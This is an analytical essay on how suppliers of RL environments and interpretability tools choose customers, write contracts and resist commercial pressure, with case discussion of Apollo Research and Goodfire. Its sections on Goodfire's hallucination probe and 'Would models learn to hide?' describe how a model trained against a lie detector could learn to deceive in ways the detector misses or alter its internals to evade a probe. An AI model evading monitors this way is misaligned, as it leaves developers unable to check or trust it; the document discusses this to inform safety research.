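A supplier can better enforce limits on use if it keeps control of the product. A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can inspect requests and block the customer. A company that rents out computers can cut off access but may not know what the customer is computing. If Fellgate hands over its tasks as software, Cinder can copy them and use them in private. Fellgate could instead keep the tasks on its own servers, but Cinder might refuse to let an outsider watch its model train.

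Limits on public statements are easier to enforce. If an evaluator forbids Cinder from advertising a test result as proof of safety, anyone can see whether Cinder has complied.

A powerful customer may also punish a supplier for setting limits. Anthropic limits the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon banned its technology after a disagreement over AI safety. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation. A company with twenty engineers might not survive long enough to get such a ruling.

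#### Audit rights

An audit raises q, the chance of finding a breach, if the auditor can see the relevant records. Large developers are unlikely to open their training records to a small supplier that also works for their competitors. An independent auditor could check a single fact, such as which models Cinder trained on the tasks, and tell Fellgate only whether Cinder had complied. Fellgate could also require Cinder to keep an outside evaluator, which would cost Cinder nothing extra if it had already agreed to one.

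An audit right is of little use if the developer can redact the records the auditor most needs to see. The contract should therefore name those records in advance and treat a refusal to show them as a breach.

#### Termination

A supplier can reserve the right to leave for any reason or only for stated ones. A right to leave for any reason is easier to use, because the supplier doesn't have to prove anything. But if the developer can't predict what would make the supplier leave, it has no particular reason to behave better and will mainly look for a substitute. Roytburg quotes an investor who gave the SpaceX deal an 80 percent chance of lasting two years and attributed the other 20 percent to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

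If a contract states the reasons a supplier can stop deliveries, the developer knows what standard to meet, provided both sides can tell when a reason applies. "Harms humanity" is too vague for that. It would be more useful to let Fellgate stop deliveries if Alder withdrew its published conditions for pausing, missed the deadline for an outside audit or hid a serious incident for more than 30 days. Alder could still meet these terms while becoming less careful in ways the contract didn't mention, so Fellgate might also want the right to stop without giving a reason.

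Many suppliers of computing power can no longer freely choose which developers to supply. Infobae reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly can't be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and doesn't correct it. Anthropic has to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Unless the contracts define careless AI development as a breach, those suppliers probably can't end them early over it.

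#### Short terms

A short contract lets a supplier judge the developer again without proving a breach. This suits a field where a policy can change in a month, but it also gives the developer less certainty, and either side may have to pay for that. SpaceX and Anthropic pushed back the earliest date for giving notice as their deal grew, which suggests that expensive computing is hard to supply on terms that either side can quickly abandon.

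A seller of RL environments has more freedom because it doesn't have to recover the cost of a data centre. Fellgate could deliver its tasks in quarterly batches and review Alder's conduct before each one. It couldn't take back earlier batches, so it should keep the most valuable tasks until it has seen how Alder behaves with the others.

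## How the supplier's own incentives change whom it serves

The last of the five claims behind customer selection is that a supplier keeps to its policy even when that costs it money. Fellgate could judge Alder and Cinder correctly, write sensible contracts and still end up working mostly for Cinder, because it has wages to pay and may have investors to satisfy.

### Why safety suppliers take paying customers

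A supplier could avoid some of this pressure by relying on donations. *The case for AGI safety products* argues for selling products instead. Its writer is from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The post was published as Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter requires it to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Alongside its research, Apollo now builds products that monitor and control AI programming agents.

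Paying customers provide data and feedback that researchers would struggle to get otherwise. A company that monitors thousands of agents sees many real failures and can quickly learn whether its software catches them. The writer expects some of the resulting methods to carry over to severe risks. Engineers may be able to adapt a reliable way of catching an agent that leaks private data to catch one that works against its developer. Access controls that keep out human intruders also restrict a misaligned model.

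Sales can also pay for work on a large scale. The writer expected that by 2026 or 2027 it would be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing power for automated safety research, and guessed that investors provide such sums faster than donors do. The market for AI safety could eventually be large too, since IT security is about 5 to 10 percent of the size of the IT market and AI safety might reach a similar share. One reader expected the safety tax to be negative for such products, because AI that people can understand and control is worth more to the companies that use it.

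If safety is profitable, ordinary businesses may provide it without founders who worry about catastrophes. The writer replies that these businesses would probably arrive years later and respond to harms that had already happened, which is too late for the worst risks.

The whole argument depends on lessons from today's AI systems applying to much more capable ones. The writer expects those systems to be scaled-up versions of current ones, and accepts that the argument shouldn't convince anyone who disagrees. Most work on theory and governance has no obvious buyer, so the writer would leave it to non-profits. For the rest, safety products are a good idea if and only if the incentives to sell them align with making AI meaningfully safer. Monitoring looked like the most obvious candidate, but the writer acknowledged that nobody had verified this in practice.

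That condition has to hold when the company starts and each time it decides what to build next and who will get it.

### A few large buyers

Most sellers of RL environments have at most three customers, so losing one can put the company out of business. Suppose Fellgate's twenty engineers cost $8 million a year. While it has a waiting list, Fellgate can refuse Cinder without losing money by selling the same hours to Alder.

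Then demand weakens, perhaps because developers are building more tasks themselves. Alder now wants $5.5 million of work a year and Cinder wants $5 million. If Fellgate serves both, it makes $2.5 million a year in profit. If it serves only Alder, it loses $2.5 million a year, so the $5 million it has in the bank lets it keep refusing Cinder for two years. A policy that a founder announced during a boom is therefore weak evidence of what the company will do in a slump.

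Selecting customers strictly also gives a supplier less power over the ones it keeps. If Fellgate refuses Cinder, it depends entirely on Alder. Alder could ask for a lower price, or for programming simulators in place of fault-finding tasks, and Fellgate would find it hard to say no. The terms of Fellgate's contract also become weaker. Fellgate can threaten to stop deliveries if Alder withdraws its published conditions for pausing, but Alder knows that stopping deliveries would put Fellgate out of business.

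Fellgate could protect itself by also selling to banks and hospitals. But the Apollo writer warns that because the big developers are a small market, a safety company can drift towards products for ordinary businesses, with no clear reason to think that this work helps with frontier AI.

### Better pay for capability work

The Apollo writer calls the general danger "getting pulled sideways". For example, an organisation starts by selling safety evaluations to developers. The developers also want capability evaluations and RL environments, which are more profitable, so the organisation starts making them. Another organisation builds software to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, finds customers will pay more to use it for analysing capabilities, and moves its engineers to that work.

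This can happen without anyone deciding to give up on safety. Suppose ten of Fellgate's engineers make fault-finding tasks and bring in $450,000 each per year, while the other ten make programming simulators and bring in $600,000 each. Each engineer costs $400,000 a year. If each team spends its profit on hiring, the safety team grows by 12.5 percent a year and the simulator team by 50 percent. After three years, the teams have about 14 and 34 engineers, and the safety team's share of the staff has fallen from half to 30 percent.

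The safety team did grow, though, so the drift is easy to defend. The Apollo writer considers motivated reasoning one of the main ways such companies fail, and is personally concerned about it. A founder can nearly always find an argument that trading safety for profit will be better for safety in the long run. The founder might say that capability environments help the company grow and so increase its safety budget, or that the company learns to build better monitors for dangerous failures by building monitors for everyday ones. The writer thinks both arguments can be true, but that it is very hard to tell when they are.

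Fellgate could at least test the argument about the budget. The simulator team makes $2 million a year, which would pay for five more safety engineers. The founders could promise to spend the money that way, then publish what they spent. If the profit kept going into more simulators, they would have to admit the argument had failed. But keeping the promise wouldn't prove that five extra safety engineers outweigh ten people making simulators, since that depends on λ, the relative harm of capability progress.

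One reader of the post thought safety founders worry too much about this. Many successful start-ups change direction at least once, so a founder could build whatever sells, then work on safety a year later with more money and a bigger team. This could work if the same people were still in control and still wanted to work on safety.

### What investors expect

Start-up investors expect many of their companies to fail, so they need the survivors to grow enormously. A company that makes a steady $2.5 million a year may suit its founders but disappoints these investors. The Apollo writer accepts that a lot of good safety research could be profitable only on a small scale. For that work, the writer suggests a non-profit, a small consultancy or a loss-making division of a larger organisation.

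Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, has taken the opposite route. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024. According to Contrary Research, Ho and Balsam left their previous start-up in 2023 because they believed reducing AI's risks was the most critical challenge to work on. In February 2026, Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists B Capital, Salesforce and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the investors.

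An investor who bought at that price and hopes to make ten times the money needs Goodfire to be worth $12.5 billion. Goodfire would find it hard to reach that value while refusing the richest buyers in the industry, unless it found another large market. This pressure can affect whom Goodfire serves even if investors never demand that it supply a particular developer, because the founders accepted the valuation and know what it implies.

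### When a developer buys the supplier

A supplier can refuse a developer for years and then sell itself to that developer. If Cinder bought Fellgate, it would get every simulator Fellgate had made and the engineers who knew how to make more. It could also stop Fellgate from supplying Alder. Refusal may make a purchase more likely, since a developer that can't buy the product may still be able to buy the company. If Fellgate had been losing money because it refused Cinder, its owners would also have a good reason to sell.

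A developer can get most of what it wants from a supplier without buying the whole company, as Meta did with Scale AI and Google reportedly did with Mechanize. Developers also commonly take small stakes in suppliers. Anthropic, for example, invested in the round that Goodfire described in *Announcing our $50M Series A*. A small stake doesn't normally let a developer choose a supplier's other customers, but it could make that developer awkward to refuse.

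### Goodfire's plan to shape training

Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, McGrath, proposes using interpretability tools to see what a model is about to learn from each piece of training data, and letting it learn only some of that. He calls this intentional design.

His example is a text that does simple mathematics in the speech of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at mathematics, but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. The proposed method works roughly like this:

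1. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks the model's internal activity down into many separate features, and software labels each one in plain language.
2. The software estimates how much the text would affect each feature. At each point in the text, it calculates a × (d · g), then averages the results. Here a is how active the feature is, d is the direction in the model's internal activity that represents it, and g is the gradient, which training uses to work out how the model should change.
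3. A person, or another AI model following written principles, decides which changes to keep. In the example, they keep the mathematics and reject the pirate speech.
4. An algorithm alters the training accordingly.

Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns the same thing another way. McGrath says that other algorithms avoid this by not fighting the training process, and that Goodfire's current ones can shape relatively simple behaviour.

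McGrath expects intentional design to help align models and also to let them learn more from less feedback, which is a gain in capabilities. Goodfire would therefore find it difficult to sell the safety benefit alone, as was also true of RLHF. So it would have to think harder about which customers to supply than the seller of a pure safety product would.

#### The hallucination experiment

In an early demonstration of the idea, Goodfire used a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect signs of hallucination. Goodfire then used the probe's readings in reinforcement learning to reward the model for hallucinating less.

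A model could learn to evade the probe by changing its internal activity while continuing to hallucinate. To prevent this, Goodfire ran the probe on a copy of the model that stayed fixed during training, so the model being trained could influence its reward only through what it wrote.

Goodfire's *Our Series B* reports that training of this kind halved one language model's hallucinations. According to McGrath, the method kept working through billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of reinforcement learning. He was surprised that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model as well as in the frozen copy.

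This is encouraging, but the company that reports the result hopes to sell the method. Hallucination is also an easy case, because most hallucinations are mistakes and the model gains nothing by concealing them. The experiment doesn't show how well the probe would work on a model that was deliberately deceiving its developer.

#### Would models learn to hide?

Suppose a model lies in 10 percent of its answers and a detector catches nine lies out of ten, so the detector flags 9 percent of answers. The developer then trains the model against the detector until it flags only 1 percent. The detector would give this same reading whether the model now lies in about 1 percent of its answers or still lies in 10 percent, but in a way that lets the detector catch only one lie in ten.

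The developer needs another tool, one it has never used in training, to tell them apart. Many safety researchers want to keep interpretability only for this purpose. McGrath agrees there is a tension and suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. He admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent the two sets can be. He calls all the potential solutions hypothetical.

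*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by a Google DeepMind researcher, defends this line of work. All training rewards some imperfect sign of good behaviour, and the researcher sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's outputs but forbid training on its internal activity. Some things may be much easier to specify using internal activity, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. The researcher is more worried about repeatedly retraining the probe that reads this activity during training, which could teach the model to become unreadable to probes in general. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably train a new one afterwards. It is also unclear whether interpretability is good enough to be a final check, and the researcher doesn't yet trust any lie detector for AI.

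A commenter answered that developers tend to use any helpful method until somebody proves that it hides bad behaviour, when they should first have evidence that it doesn't. This may be the most serious objection for a supplier. A university laboratory can study a method for years without selling it, but a company that has raised $150 million has a strong reason to start selling before anyone knows whether the method hides bad behaviour. If the critics are right, choosing a careful customer offers only partial protection, because Alder would lose its ability to check its models just as Cinder would.

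### Would Goodfire rule out frontier developers?

On 5 February 2026, Goodfire announced its new funding and published McGrath's essay. On the forum LessWrong, *themanxloiner's shortform* asked whether the funding was a big deal. A critic replied that Goodfire's approach would probably make interpretability harder overall, because its policy was to train against the available measurements.

McGrath said in the discussion that he would endorse such techniques in a frontier training run only if there were a strong solution for separating training tools from testing tools. He also committed Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence.

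The critic asked how Goodfire could keep the second commitment without refusing to serve the leading developers, which all say they want to build self-improving AI in the next two or three years. Wouldn't they be among its main customers? McGrath thought this highly unlikely, because commercially they would be terrible customers:

- They are close to being a single buyer, since any of them would want exclusive use. A deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile.
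- A developer facing an enormous bill would have a huge incentive to do without Goodfire, and the work is very close to what developers already do well.
- The best techniques would probably need major changes to a developer's training system, so Goodfire could hardly sell them without revealing how they worked.

The DeepMind researcher also thought it was a bad business plan. A developer won't pay much more than it would cost to rediscover the technique, which the researcher guessed would be no more than $25 million and probably far less. With about five possible customers, Goodfire could hope for at most $125 million, a tenth of its valuation. People agreed less about how hard the technique would be to install. One commenter said the changes would take a few days at most.

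#### Why McGrath wouldn't promise

If leading developers were such unlikely customers, Goodfire would seem to lose little by promising not to serve them. McGrath gave three reasons for not doing so:

- Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring models in use, which he thought were almost certainly harmless.
- If Goodfire ever found a training technique that met a high standard of safety, it would want to be able to get the technique used. He said it would be worthless "unless actually deployed when it counts", though he hadn't worked out how that would happen.
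- Some techniques might be helpful for alignment and add only a small, limited amount of capability. He gave reducing hallucinations as an example, and thought it could make sense to sell these too.

The critic was somewhat reassured, but expected a leading developer to become a customer in a different way, by using Goodfire's products or partnering with it and later buying the company. An acquisition would avoid most of the problems McGrath had listed, since the buyer would get exclusive use and the secrets along with the staff. Other founders had done well by building machine-learning companies to sell to frontier developers.

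The critic also couldn't see how Goodfire's investors expected to profit, if not from frontier training. The DeepMind researcher was somewhat puzzled too, but thought that scientific discoveries might be lucrative, or that investors were making a speculative bet on an exciting field. The researcher thought companies that adapt publicly available models would be better customers, because there are many more of them and they have less in-house expertise.

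McGrath's first two reasons are good. A supplier should usually sell pure safety products to everyone, and a reliable alignment technique does the most good in the most capable models. But both are compatible with a narrower promise. Goodfire could agree not to sell training techniques to frontier developers until outside researchers had confirmed that a separate set of testing tools still worked, while remaining free to sell monitoring tools to anyone. The third reason is weaker because it lets Goodfire decide how much added capability counts as small, and motivated reasoning could easily affect that decision.

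#### What Goodfire has sold

Goodfire named the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners when it announced the funding. Goodfire and the Arc Institute have studied AI models trained on DNA, as Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* describes. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Balsam and McGrath, mentions a first wave of blue-chip customers.

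This fits what McGrath said on LessWrong, that intentional design was one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profitability. But people who had worked with the company had told the critic that it was central to the sales pitch.

There appears to be no public report of Goodfire selling a training technique to a frontier developer since then. This is only weak evidence that no sale has happened, because companies in this trade keep many of their contracts secret. Microsoft is the most interesting company on the list because it also trains its own general-purpose models.

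### Ways to bind a supplier

Founders can try to commit themselves before they face pressure, ideally before they take investment, because investors will have a say in any restriction added later. The Apollo writer suggests programmes that would pay founders to explore an idea for six months before they choose a legal form. The money would then become an investment if they chose a public benefit corporation, or a donation if they chose a non-profit.

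#### Public benefit status

In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. If Fellgate had this status, its directors could turn down Cinder's $5 million without much fear that shareholders would win a lawsuit over it.

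Public benefit corporation status allows a supplier to refuse a sale but doesn't require it to. If Fellgate's stated purpose were to make AI safer, its directors could sell Cinder anything they sincerely believed would help. People outside the company can't sue if they disagree, and shareholders can vote to abandon the status. Anthropic and OpenAI are both built around public benefit corporations, and both still compete to build more capable models.

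#### Published customer policies

Publishing a policy makes it more embarrassing to abandon. It also attracts employees who care about the policy and may resign or complain if the company drops it. Fellgate's policy could list which products the company sells to everyone and which it sells only to developers that meet stated conditions. It could also promise six months' notice of any change, so the founders couldn't abandon it the week a large order arrived.

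Fellgate can still rewrite the policy, as several developers have done with their promises to pause. A breach would also be hard to spot because its customers are secretive, though an independent accountant could check the customer list each year. The policy would still have to define "capability product" clearly, or the accountant couldn't confirm that Fellgate hadn't sold one to Cinder.

#### Non-profit funding

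A non-profit has no shareholders expecting a return, and a donor can cover the losses from refusing a customer. In the slump described earlier, a grant of $2.5 million a year would let Fellgate refuse Cinder indefinitely. The donor might not get much for the money, though. If rivals could supply 80 percent of what Cinder wanted, refusing its $5 million order would deprive Cinder of only about $1 million worth of work.

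Non-profit status removes pressure from investors, but a non-profit supplier can still depend on a few donors, much as a company can depend on a few large buyers. A supplier with one main donor has to keep that donor happy, and the donor may own shares in a developer. A customer that offers to pay for the next project can also put pressure on a non-profit. Epoch AI, for example, was a non-profit when it agreed to OpenAI's terms for FrontierMath.

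#### Caps on profit

A company can cap its investors' returns and give anything above the cap to a charity or spend it on safety research. This makes extreme growth less attractive to investors and gives them less reason to push for a sale at a very high price.

A cap on investors' returns doesn't change their incentives until they reach it. Suppose investors put $5 million into Fellgate with a cap of ten times their money. If Fellgate made a profit of $2.5 million a year, they would want Cinder's business for 20 years. They would reach a cap of twice their money after four years, but few investors would accept one that low. Companies can also remove a cap once it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI limited its first outside investors to 100 times their money in 2019 and dropped its caps when it reorganised in 2025.

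#### Limits on a sale

The founders could give a trust or a non-profit a special share with the power to veto a sale. This is the most direct protection against Cinder buying Fellgate, and it still works if the founders change their minds or leave. Investors will probably pay less as a result, since a sale is one of the main ways they get their money back.

Fellgate's veto should cover not only full takeovers but also large minority stakes and any licence that hands over most of its tools. A rule that applied only when somebody bought more than half the company would not have covered Meta's 49 percent stake in Scale AI. A rule about selling shares would not have covered Google's deal with Mechanize, because Google licensed the technology and hired people, according to Infobae. Even then, if Fellgate went bankrupt, its creditors might be able to sell the tools to Cinder.

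A veto cannot stop Fellgate's engineers from taking jobs at Cinder, and California law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable. Fellgate can still protect Alder from being cut off by selling it a permanent licence and a full copy of the tasks. Alder could then keep using them whoever owns Fellgate, although it would have to make any new ones itself.
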